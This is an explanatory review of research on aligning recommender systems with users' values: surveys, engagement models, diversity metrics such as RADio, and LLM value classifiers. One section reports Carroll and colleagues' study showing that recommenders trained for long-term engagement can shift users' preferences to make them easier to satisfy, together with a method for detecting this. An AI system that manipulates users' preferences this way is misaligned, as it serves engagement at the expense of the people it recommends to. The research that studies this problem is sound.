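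*Project HERMES*, run by KInIT, a Slovak research institute, had people from different groups rate 31 values based on the list by Stray and colleagues. Business staff emphasised organisational goals and efficiency, outsiders emphasised well-being and effects on society, and developers preferred values they could turn into technical requirements, such as accuracy and explainability. KInIT's account gives no figures, so the size of these differences is unclear. The developers' preference is still worrying, because a team that lets them choose the values may end up with those that are easiest to measure.

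### Designing with the people affected

In most of this research, people answer questions and the company decides what to do with the answers. Ekstrand et al. want stakeholders to share that decision, an approach they call participatory recommendation. It draws on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia as a way for workers and their trade unions to influence the technology in their workplaces. Ekstrand et al. describe four levels of participation. In consultation, designers informally ask people for their opinions. In involvement, people can contribute more substantially to decisions. In participation, they guide the design and may set its agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say over the project's goals and outcomes.

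One case concerns schoolteachers looking for non-fiction that young pupils can read, ideally something written for a real audience, such as a newspaper article, rather than a textbook. In interviews, teachers said they often couldn't find what they wanted on Google and that search engines led them to paywalled pages. They wanted a recommender that would match pupils' interests, filter texts by difficulty and find free material that fitted the curriculum.

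Engineers could build the tool from those requests without consulting the teachers again. Under co-production, the teachers would also help decide what the software learns to predict, how to test it and whether it is good enough to use. For example, they might point out that a strict reading-level filter would hide slightly harder texts that a child sometimes needs. They could also conclude that they don't need a recommender, because Ekstrand et al. want the group to define the problem before anyone assumes that software is the answer. Engineers would still advise on what is feasible and what side effects a design might have, but they would no longer have the final say.

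This idea is attractive but largely untested. Teachers can judge the texts a system recommends to them, but nobody can tell from one list whether the system treats publishers fairly, since that requires statistics about many lists. Ekstrand et al. admit that researchers still have to develop much of what non-experts need to evaluate such things. They expect the approach to start with small systems, and suggest that designs for global platforms could combine lessons from many local projects. It is unclear how well that would work, because the local groups will disagree and someone will have to decide how to combine their lessons. Ekstrand et al. also argue for sharing power mainly on moral and practical grounds. It would be useful to know whether teachers get better results from a tool they helped to build than from one built by engineers who interviewed them well.

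### Who is missing, and when consultation changes nothing

Researchers usually hear from people who are easy to reach. A survey inside an app misses everyone who gave up on the app, and these may be the people it served worst. Non-users, such as the man in the arrest story, have no account to complain through. In *Project HERMES*, KInIT sorted groups by how strongly the system affected their values and how much influence they had over its design, then gave workshop priority to those who were strongly affected but had little influence. Ekstrand et al. suggest asking the first participants who else should be included. They reject the cheaper option of replacing participants with AI-generated answers, because it conflicts with the purpose of representing people.

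Inviting people to take part may not be enough. A junior employee, for example, is unlikely to criticise a system in front of the manager who commissioned it. Friedman and colleagues therefore advise making participation as free of risk as possible, and finding an advocate for people who can't take part themselves, such as young children. Power remains a difficult subject for the method, and Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) include it among eight "grand challenges" for the field.

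Even a value that everyone supports can get lost inside an organisation. For *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten studied the Dutch public broadcaster NPO while it was redesigning the recommender on its video site. They attended meetings, read project documents and interviewed staff, users and people outside the organisation. The main value guiding the redesign was pluriformity, which roughly means offering a range of perspectives, and the project team discussed its meaning at length.

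Pluriformity had only a small role in the existing algorithm, which weighed five factors. One of these, "public values", combined users' ratings of programmes on eight values, including pluriformity. With equal weights throughout, pluriformity would have made up 2.5% of the score. The development team didn't know how to turn the goal of greater pluriformity into software, and didn't consider it their job. Other project members struggled to tell the developers what to build, partly because they knew little about programming. Most users interviewed had never heard of pluriformity or had only a vague idea of it.

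Harbers and colleagues conclude that value-sensitive design too often treats "the designer" as one person. At NPO, one group chose the value and another wrote the code. More interviews with viewers would therefore have made little difference until somebody took responsibility for connecting the two groups' work.

In other cases, the organisation does not intend to change anything. Critics call it "participation-washing" when a company holds a workshop, collects comments on a finished design and then advertises that it listened. Ekstrand et al. mention this criticism and acknowledge a related conflict between sharing power and making a profit. If users ask for a change that would reduce the time they spend on a platform funded by advertising, the company has a strong reason not to make it.

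Participants can best protect themselves by finding out beforehand what their answers could change. A food-donation service, for instance, let the people affected help build its rule for allocating donations, and such a rule is much harder to ignore than a set of comments. A company that won't go that far can still commit itself in advance. The newspaper could announce before its survey that it will drop any feature that more than 10% of readers strongly oppose, and name the editor responsible for doing so.

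## Inferring what users want from what they do and say

Interviews and workshops reach few people, but a recommender has to estimate what every user wants each time they open the app. It can use revealed preferences, which are what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want. Economists have usually trusted behaviour more, because people's answers often fail to predict what they do. Platforms also rely mostly on behaviour.

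Behaviour is weak evidence of what people value because the same action can have many causes. Suppose a woman watches all seven minutes of a video claiming that her town's tap water is contaminated. She may have enjoyed it, feared for her children, or wanted to check the claim so that she could correct a neighbour. The platform records seven minutes in each case, but she would enjoy a similar video tomorrow only in the first. Likes are ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at an awards ceremony may like the ceremony, the celebrity or her dress.

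### A model of two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this ambiguity could mislead even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, and it decides whether to open the app at all. The model treats System 2's preferences as the person's real ones. A session works as follows:

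1. The user views an item. While System 2 is still interested, each item brings an average benefit of v. It also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
2. After each item, System 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items bring no benefit but still cost W each.
3. With probability p, the item also appeals to System 1, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise System 2 decides, and it leaves if it has lost interest.

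Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span". On average, System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items, and System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). This gives two equations:

- Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, System 2 anticipates this and the user stays away.

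Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. A feed of celebrity gossip has q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, so an average session lasts 2 + 3 = 5 items and the net benefit is 4 − 3 = 1. A feed of woodworking lessons has q = 0.8 and p = 0. Its sessions also average 5 items, but the net benefit is 2/0.2 = 10. The platform observes the same average session length for both feeds, although the woodworking feed gives the user ten times the net benefit.

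Experiments on session length wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the platform gradually makes the gossip feed more moreish and changes nothing else, the equations give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

An engineer who tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

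Engagement can also mislead when System 1 plays no part. People may keep watching a long series of instructional videos because it takes so long to reach the point. With v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0, sessions last 5 items and the net benefit is 2.5. With shorter, better videos, where v = 3 and q = 0.5, sessions would last only 2 items but the net benefit would be 4.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that appeals to a user's impulsive side may also be more enjoyable on reflection.

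A platform can look for other evidence about which situation it is in. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. It could also suggest a break during a session. If many people leave when it does, System 1 was probably keeping them there. Longer sessions are also a warning sign if fewer people are opening the app.

The model proves that session length can't distinguish between these cases, but it doesn't estimate how common each one is. It also relies on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the reflective side decides when to open the app, though many people open it without thinking. The other is that this side is right about what is good for the person. A tired nurse may believe she ought to watch documentaries but benefit more from half an hour of comedy.

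### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. This comparison matters because angry tweets in a feed might simply reflect whom the person chose to follow.

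Participants then saw the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which emotions the author expressed and how it made them feel. If they considered the tweet political, they also said whether it was hostile to their political opponents and whether it changed how they felt about those opponents.

The study reports differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. Participants wanted the tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Tweets in that feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents (0.24 SD each). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time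 on the engagement-based feed so, at least for political content, the feed people used more was not the one whose tweets they said they preferred.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want more. They then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty available. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

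Unfortunately, the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. Readers also saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing readers more tweets from their own. But that rule adds a social aim that users had not asked for.

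The drawback may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. About half of them were tweets that Twitter had chosen for engagement, so the pool may have included few of the civil tweets from opponents that participants might have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people would choose a less one-sided feed if they stopped to think. They may favour their own political side deliberately, and not just on impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast this result with a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people of the user's own race or religion.

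### Predicting the answers of people who were never asked

Participants in that study rated every tweet, but a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of what it shows. It therefore trains a model on the answers it has to estimate what everyone else would have said. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls using surveys as recommendation signals "far from pervasive".

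Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model of this kind for Facebook's short videos. Every day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers convert each answer into a yes or no and use the results to train a small model. Its inputs include the main system's predictions, such as how likely the viewer is to like or share the video. The small model learns which patterns of predicted behaviour go with a yes, so it can estimate the probability of a yes for any viewer and video.

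When Facebook's earlier rules classified a video as matching someone's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2% and increased the share of real matches it found from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is a real improvement, but it mainly shows that training a system on a survey question can improve users' answers to it.

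Predictions about individuals remain uncertain. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful on average across millions of choices, but they are likely to be wrong about people whose reasons are unusual. A medical student and a squeamish teenager may both stare at a video of an operation, and the model will score it the same for both unless their other behaviour distinguishes them. Several platforms also found that a model worked better for some users than for others, or for some subjects, such as cats, than for others, such as politics. These platforms may need to collect extra answers where the model does badly.

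The answers themselves can be misleading in several ways:

- Wording. People are reluctant to choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has therefore offered mostly flattering options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".
- The wish to look good. Someone may not want to admit that a post made them angry, or that they enjoy gossip. Platforms often get different results if they ask whether a post would make "people" angry. Researchers have long used indirect questions like this to avoid biased answers, but the replies then depend on what users believe about others, and those beliefs may be wrong.
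- Non-response. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users about a type of video. Of the 100 heavy users who answer, 80 approve of it, and of the 20 light users who answer, 8 do. The raw approval rate is 73%, but it falls to 60% if each light user's answer counts five times to make up for the missing ones.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues made a similar correction to a survey that Meta ran in 18 countries. They estimated each person's chance of answering from characteristics such as age, region and past activity, and gave more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. They also asked about videos that people had skipped, since a survey of finished videos would miss much of what viewers disliked. But weighting can correct only for differences that the platform records. If dissatisfied light users ignore the survey and satisfied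 ones answer it, giving light users' answers more weight won't show what the dissatisfied ones think.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a platform can also try different wordings of a survey question until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but a company that chooses a question for this reason is using the survey to support a decision it has already made.

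### Return visits as evidence of reflection

Some researchers instead look for reflective preferences in whether people come back. Bakhshi and colleagues tested how well answers to three survey questions helped predict whether someone would return the next day. Their baseline model, based on 28 days of past activity, was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about whether they would return for similar posts raised this to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

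Asking users whether they will return is therefore useful to a company that wants them to. The woman who watched the tap water video might truthfully say that she is very likely to return, because she is frightened. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their work, which included a 14-day experiment, doesn't establish any longer-term value to users.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues try to separate the two motives by how long their effects last. They assume that a session makes another visit more likely for a while, and that the part of this effect due to impulse fades quickly while the part due to real benefit fades slowly. Suppose two sessions each lead to 0.3 extra visits on average, one through impulse and the other through benefit. If the effects fade at rates of 2 and 0.1 per day, about 86% of the impulsive visits would happen within a day, while about half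 of the others would come after the first week. An algorithm could use this difference in timing to infer which items bring people back because they benefited, and recommend more of those.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if their model is right and certain mild conditions hold, the data are enough to separate the two effects. They also recovered the two effects in experiments, but only on artificial data they had generated. The approach depends on impulses fading faster than benefits, and the model leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone may return for years to something that does them no good. The approach could also undervalue a job site that finds someone work so quickly that they never need the site again.

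Cunningham notes that nobody can directly observe how much one item contributes to a person's long-term use of a platform. That would require knowing what the same person would have done without seeing the item, so platforms have to infer the effect from experiments.

### When the recommender changes what people want

All these methods try to discover preferences that already exist, but a feed can also lead people to want what it supplies, as in the earlier example of angry political videos. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period have an incentive to do this. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content caters to them or because people who hold them respond more predictably. A system can shift tastes without a plan to manipulate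 anyone, because training rewards whatever raises total engagement, and changing what people like may be one way to raise it.

Carroll and colleagues propose checking for this before launch. Engineers would train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They would compare those changes with "safe shifts", changes they have some reason to trust. One crude standard is no change. Another is the change that would occur if people saw random items, which is meant to approximate life without a recommender.

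The researchers tested this on simulated users and judged each system's recommendations by three sets of preferences. Higher scores mean that the chosen items suited those preferences better:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
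| Long-term, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement looked best when judged by the preferences users had at the time. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users had started with. The penalty fixed most of this problem but lowered the engagement score by about 30%.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewarded the recommender for changing people's preferences, so the experiment shows that their method can detect such changes, not that real platforms cause them. Their standards for safe shifts are also debatable. A man who discovers through recommendations that he loves the cello may be glad of the change, but both standards would count it against the system. And if an earlier recommender shaped his starting preferences, protecting them would preserve its influence.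 The researchers accept that their approach will penalise some harmless changes, and they don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed.

Surveys don't solve this problem, because someone whose tastes have changed may sincerely approve of the feed that changed them. It would help to ask people early on what they hope to get from the service, and later whether they welcome how their viewing has changed. A platform could also randomly assign new users to different feeds and compare how their tastes develop. If all the groups were happy with the result, designers would still need a standard such as autonomy to decide whether any feed had influenced people unfairly.

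### Matching the evidence to the claim

Watch time is good evidence that the woman will probably watch another video about tap water. To claim that such videos interest her, the platform needs answers from her, or at least from people like her. To claim that they are worth her time, it needs to ask that question separately, because a frightened parent could say that a video matched her interests perfectly even if it wasn't worth her time. To claim that the videos make people return, it needs an experiment in which some users see fewer of them. None of this would show that she is better off, which also depends on whether the water is contaminated.

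A platform needs more evidence of what users want when a wrong guess would do more harm. For comedy clips, it can rely mostly on behaviour, because a bad guess wastes a few seconds. A gripping video about health or politics can do more damage, and Milli and colleagues found that people rejected what the engagement-based feed chose for them on these topics. Here the platform should survey a random sample of viewers, including those who scrolled past.

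## Turning a value into a measure

Clicks and survey answers mostly record how people respond to single items. Some values, such as diversity, are properties of a whole list, so a news service that wants to recommend diverse articles needs another way to measure them. Researchers use the term operationalisation for turning a broad value into something a team can measure. Work at the Dutch broadcaster NPO stalled at this step because the developers didn't know how to express pluriformity in software.

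Engineers usually measure diversity by intra-list distance. They score how different each pair of items in a list is, normally by comparing the words, and take the average. A football report and a pancake recipe would score highly. An article in favour of a new bypass and one against it would score lower, because both are full of words like "traffic" and "council". Yet the second pair would be more useful to a reader about to vote on the bypass. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) describes a gap between technical metrics like this one and the "grand concepts", such as democracy, that make people want diverse news.

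### What diversity is for

Which lists count as diverse depends on what the news should do for people. In 2019 Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam described four views of this, each based on a theory of democracy. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, a framework for measuring diversity in news, list what each view asks of a recommender:

| View of democracy | What news should do | Mix of viewpoints | Should readers see the same stories? | Tone |
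|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help people pursue their own interests | No target | Not necessarily | No target |
| Participatory | Prepare people to act as citizens | In proportion to how common each is | Mostly | Somewhat emotional |
| Deliberative | Support reasoned debate | Equal | Mostly | Calm |
| Critical | Challenge injustice and the status quo | Rare viewpoints most prominent | No target | Emotional |

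A recommender that only learns each reader's tastes follows the liberal view. In a longer version of the paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) remark that most current systems follow this view inadvertently, but they consider none of the four views inherently better and leave the choice to each media organisation. That seems fine for a private magazine, but a public broadcaster that everyone pays for should justify its choice to its audience.

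More diversity isn't always better. *Diversity by Design* (Helm, Michael and Schelenz, 2021) discusses a chatbot that passed university students' questions to other users and let the students request respondents who were similar to or different from themselves. Some students asked about mental health. Helm and colleagues argue that the system should limit who receives such questions, because a wider range of respondents brings more risk of abuse or careless answers. They consider the same limit unethical for questions about politics or education. A single diversity target for everything on a platform would not account for this difference.

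### Comparing a list with a target

RADio measures how far a list of recommendations departs from a chosen mix. Suppose the regional newspaper has published 100 articles about the bypass, 80 for it and 20 against, and its app shows a reader eight articles for and two against. On the deliberative view, the target is an even split. RADio compares the list with this target using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on entropy. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the viewpoint of an article picked at random. With two viewpoints, it is 1 bit for an even split and 0 if all the articles take the same side.

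1. Average the two mixes. For 80/20 and 50/50, this gives 65/35.
2. Calculate the entropy of each mix by multiplying each share by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and dropping the minus sign. The average mix has an entropy of 0.934 bits, the list 0.722 and the target 1.
3. Subtract the mean entropy of the list and the target from the entropy of the average mix: 0.934 − (0.722 + 1)/2 = 0.073 bits.

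The answer is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. RADio reports the square root, which behaves more like an ordinary distance, so this list would score 0.27. Other targets give the same list quite different results:

| Target | For/against | Divergence of the 80/20 list | RADio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to what the newspaper published | 80/20 | 0 bits | 0 |
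| Equal | 50/50 | 0.07 bits | 0.27 |
| Inverse | 20/80 | 0.28 bits | 0.53 |

The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of these rows, so choosing a target is a value judgment. An editor who picks the first target will conclude that the app is working perfectly, while one who picks the third will think it is failing badly. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses these metrics, notes that the scores are not inherently good or bad. *D-RDW* (2025) sensibly prints its target values next to its results, so readers can see which standard it applied.

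The bypass example uses representation, one of RADio's five metrics, which covers viewpoints. Calibration compares the topics or difficulty of the recommended articles with what the reader has read before. Fragmentation compares one reader's list with another's. Activation measures emotional tone, and alternative voices measures whether the people mentioned belong to minority groups. Teams can try the metrics with the simplified code in Vrijenhoek's *RADio-*, or with *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), which also computes older measures.

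RADio also gives more weight to articles near the top, since many readers never scroll down. The first article counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. If the two articles against the bypass come last in the list of ten, they carry 7% of the weight. If they come first, they carry 51%, and the list almost exactly meets the equal target.

Divergence measures how far a list is from the newspaper's output but not in which direction, which is a problem for the critical view. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest that a newsroom with critical aims should look for high divergence from its overall supply of articles. Ignoring the order of articles, a list with ten for the bypass and none against diverges from the newspaper's 80/20 output by 0.11 bits, while a list with six for and four against diverges by only 0.03. A team that wanted high divergence would therefore prefer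 the list that leaves out the opponents. In Vrijenhoek and colleagues' own tests on data from MSN News, a system that chose articles at random had the highest divergence on every metric. It would be safer to set an explicit 20/80 target and aim for low divergence from it.

The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing a far-left party with a far-right one counts the same as replacing it with another left-wing party. Still, RADio at least requires a team to state its aim. In the MSN tests, intra-list distance was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all four trained recommenders, so an editor could learn almost nothing from it.

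### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure is valid if it captures the value the team cares about. To test the alternative voices metric on a large set of articles, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used software that counted a person as a minority voice if it found a name but no matching Wikipedia page. This test would count a white bank manager without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, but not Barack Obama. The researchers admit that this is a gross simplification, and they used it only to demonstrate the method. However, a manager looking at a dashboard would see a precise-looking score without that caveat.

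A measure is reliable if repeating it gives about the same answer. Human judgments are often not reliable in this sense. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, had two team members check whether the values that 84 users had asked for already appeared in a library of values. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.49. Software is more consistent, but small choices can still change its results. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found that the average calibration score rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 when they split broad categories such as sport into narrower ones such as baseball, even though the recommendations were the same. Two newspapers could compare their scores only if they used the same categories.

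A measure can also work well on average but badly for one group. People who call out racism online often repeat the abuse they received. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which members of minority groups reported that platforms had mistaken such posts for hate speech. A safety score with this fault would hide posts by the people it should protect, so a team needs to check error rates for each group separately.

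Lastly, a measure needs legitimacy, which means that the people it affects have good reason to accept who chose it and how. A newspaper can't detect a skew in its own output by comparing its recommendations with that output. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest taking the target from outside, for instance from official figures on the strength of political parties. This would be sensible in many countries, but if a ruling party has banned its main rivals and holds 95% of the seats, the target would give it 95% of the political coverage. Measuring the coverage more accurately wouldn't make that acceptable.

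### Goodhart's law

Even a good measure tends to get worse once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the newspaper's app favoured stories that include alternative voices and used the Wikipedia test to find them, reporters would soon learn to add a comment from a passer-by to every story about the bypass. The score would rise, but the minority families who live beside the route might get no more attention. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that outsiders could exploit diversity metrics in a similar way to promote their own content.

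The same thing can happen when nobody is cheating, because a ranking picks out the items with the highest scores, and some items score highly by mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate articles are excellent. A model gives top marks to all 20, but also to 29 of the other 980. It is right about 97% of the articles, yet only 20 of the 49 with top marks, or 41%, are excellent. So a measure that describes a feed well can still be a poor guide for building one. One defence is to keep a second measure, such as regular interviews with readers, out of the ranking and check whether the two still agree.

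### Classifiers that read posts for values

Diversity is a property of a list of items, but a single post can express values such as humour or compassion. A value classifier is a model that scores how strongly an item expresses a value. Large language models can now do this from a written definition of the value, which makes it practical to measure dozens of values at once.

Kolluri and colleagues used this approach to build Alexandria, a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by the values they select. They took 145 values from six published lists. Three came from psychology and social science, two from studies of what people value on Reddit and on the Chinese platform Weibo, and one from Stray and colleagues. They then reduced the list in three steps:

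1. Two researchers removed values that a classifier couldn't identify in a single post, or that depended too much on personal taste. This left 111.
2. The team tidied the definitions. "Caring for Others", for example, came from a study of tourism marketing on Weibo, so they cut the marketing and kept the concern for other people's health and happiness.
3. They ran the classifiers on posts from the feeds of 100 X users and merged values whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.6. "Happiness", for instance, disappeared into "Cheerful". This left 78.

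In the first step, Kolluri and colleagues removed "Diversity of Content", because whether a post adds variety depends on the rest of the feed. They also removed "Control over your recommender", which is a feature of the platform, not of individual posts. They weren't judging these values unimportant, but a team that relies on classifiers could easily neglect both because neither can be measured from a single post.

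A value called "Diversity" stayed in the library, defined as "Appreciating and respecting cultural differences." A user who turned it up could still get twenty nearly identical posts praising the same food festival. Merging values also has risks, because values that usually appear together can conflict, as honesty and kindness may when someone tells a friend a harsh truth. Kolluri and colleagues accept that they may have merged some distinct values to keep the library manageable.

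To score a post, Alexandria sends its text and images to a language model along with the definitions of the values the user has chosen. The model returns 0 if a value is absent or unclear, 1 if it is weakly present and 2 if it is strongly present. The model is instructed to guess when uncertain, so the scores don't indicate which answers were guesses.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a similar classifier for 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which also describes how values support or oppose each other. Their model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, using the values' definitions and two examples the researchers scored by hand. A post scores 0 if it contradicts the value or has nothing to do with it. A rant against religious customs and a photo of a cat could therefore both score 0 for tradition, so someone who wanted to avoid such rants couldn't use the tradition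 score to filter them out.

Both classifiers measure what a post expresses, which can differ from its effect on the reader. A cheerful post about a family holiday may make a lonely person feel worse.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Both teams compared their classifier with human raters. They measured its average distance from the raters' mean score, and then did the same for individual raters, comparing each with the mean of the others:

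| | Alexandria | Schwartz classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Values tested | 12 of 78 | All 19 |
| Posts | About 30 per value | 4,562 |
| Raters per post | 5 | At least 4 |
| Scale | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Classifier's mean error | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| One rater's mean error | 0.61 | 1.07 |

Alexandria was also right 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present at all. Its accuracy ranged from 100% for biological and physiological needs, such as food and sleep, to 68.8% for restraint. An individual rater did better than Alexandria on restraint and diversity, and better than the Schwartz classifier on stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

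These are good results for models without special training, but Alexandria's figures should be read with some caution. Kolluri and colleagues report no figures for the other 66 values. They left out posts that were hard to understand, and chose equal numbers of posts that the classifier had marked absent, weak and strong. This made sense for a small test, since some values are rare, but accuracy could be quite different in a real feed, where most posts don't express a given value. They also rounded the raters' mean before comparing the classifier with it, but not before comparing individual raters with it. If the mean is 1.25, a classifier that answers 1 has no error, while a person who answers 1 has an error of 0.25.

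The bigger problem is that both tests treat the average rating as the right answer. Suppose four people rate how strongly a post calling for less immigration expresses the value of security in society. Two think it expresses it very strongly and give it 6, and two think it merely expresses prejudice and give it 0. The mean is 3, so a classifier that answers 3 gets a perfect score although it agrees with nobody. Each of the four people differs from the mean of the other three by 4 points. Doing better than a human rater on this test means coming closer to the group's average, which a model could do by giving a middle rating whenever people disagree.

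Averaging ratings helps remove careless mistakes, but it also removes real disagreement about what counts as security, and readers can't tell the two apart from the published averages. Both teams used OpenAI models from 2024. Newer models may come closer to the average, but that won't show whose reading of a post is right. A platform could keep the individual ratings, report how much they vary, and check whether its classifier matches conservatives' ratings better than liberals', or one country's ratings better than another's. Alexandria's raters all lived in the United States, so its scores might suit users elsewhere less well.

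### Designing measures with the people affected

A team can also ask people what to measure before it builds anything. In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) did this for digital archives. They worked with people connected to Monasterium.net, the largest online collection of medieval charters, which holds more than 685,000 documents. In March 2025 they held hour-long discussions with 25 experts in five groups: archivists and librarians; organisations that supply digitised material; people who run the platform; researchers, teachers and students who use it; and publishers and others who use the results.

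Everyone wanted relevant recommendations, but they disagreed about much else. Some wanted every collection to get equal exposure, while others wanted to highlight the best documents. One researcher wanted only the charters they were looking for, and another wanted the system to challenge researchers' assumptions. People in several groups strongly opposed using popularity, which commercial platforms rely on heavily. One participant pointed out that 150 years without a reader may be a reason to study a document. A member of the platform group thought popular documents might still help newcomers find their way around.

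The researchers used these discussions to propose eight measures, two for each stage of a historian's work:

| Stage | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether successive recommendations form a coherent path; whether recommendations cover all collections, periods and document types |
| Interaction | Whether recommendations suit the user's current question and expertise; whether the user's controls improve the results |
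| Integration | Relevance, adjusted for how well archivists have described each document; help with finding links between documents |
| Impact | Whether recommended documents end up in publications or teaching; how well the system balances the groups' priorities |

An engineer working alone would probably have missed some of these issues. For example, one participant said the existing data perpetuated the interests of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century scholars. A target proportional to what the archive holds would preserve that bias, and so would a relevance score that favoured well-described documents. The coverage and adjusted relevance measures address both problems.

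Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues haven't yet put these measures into a working system or tested whether they match what people find satisfying. Some would be difficult to apply, because a charter that someone finds today may not appear in a book for years. The study also included few non-experts, although schoolchildren and family historians may want different things from an archive than experts do. Participants shared their views, but the researchers wrote the measures, so participants had less power than they would have in the co-production that Ekstrand et al. recommend. The last measure in the table would combine the groups' satisfaction using weights, so somebody still has to decide whether an archivist's satisfaction should count for more than a student's.

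## Putting the measure into the ranking

Once a platform can measure a value, its engineers must decide where to apply the measure. Suppose the regional newspaper runs a discussion feed, and a classifier scores each post from 0 to 1 for constructiveness, meaning how much it helps people who disagree to talk usefully. The newspaper could apply the score to the pool of candidate posts, each post's ranking score, the list as a whole, or how posts appear on screen.

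Changing the pool has the strongest effect, because abusive posts that never enter it can't be shown to a reader, however high their predicted engagement. Engineers can also add to the pool, for example by searching for constructive posts that the usual sources miss. But a post is either in the pool or out of it, so a single classifier mistake can hide an acceptable post completely.

Changing the score lets a useful but slightly rude post drop a few places instead of disappearing. But a very unconstructive post can still reach the top if its predicted engagement is high enough.

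A rule that applies to the whole list suits values that no single post has, such as diversity, and aims such as "at least three of the first ten posts should be constructive". An interface change, such as a label or a link to an opposing view, doesn't change the order. It lets readers decide what to do with the information, but they may ignore or resent it.

### The weighted score

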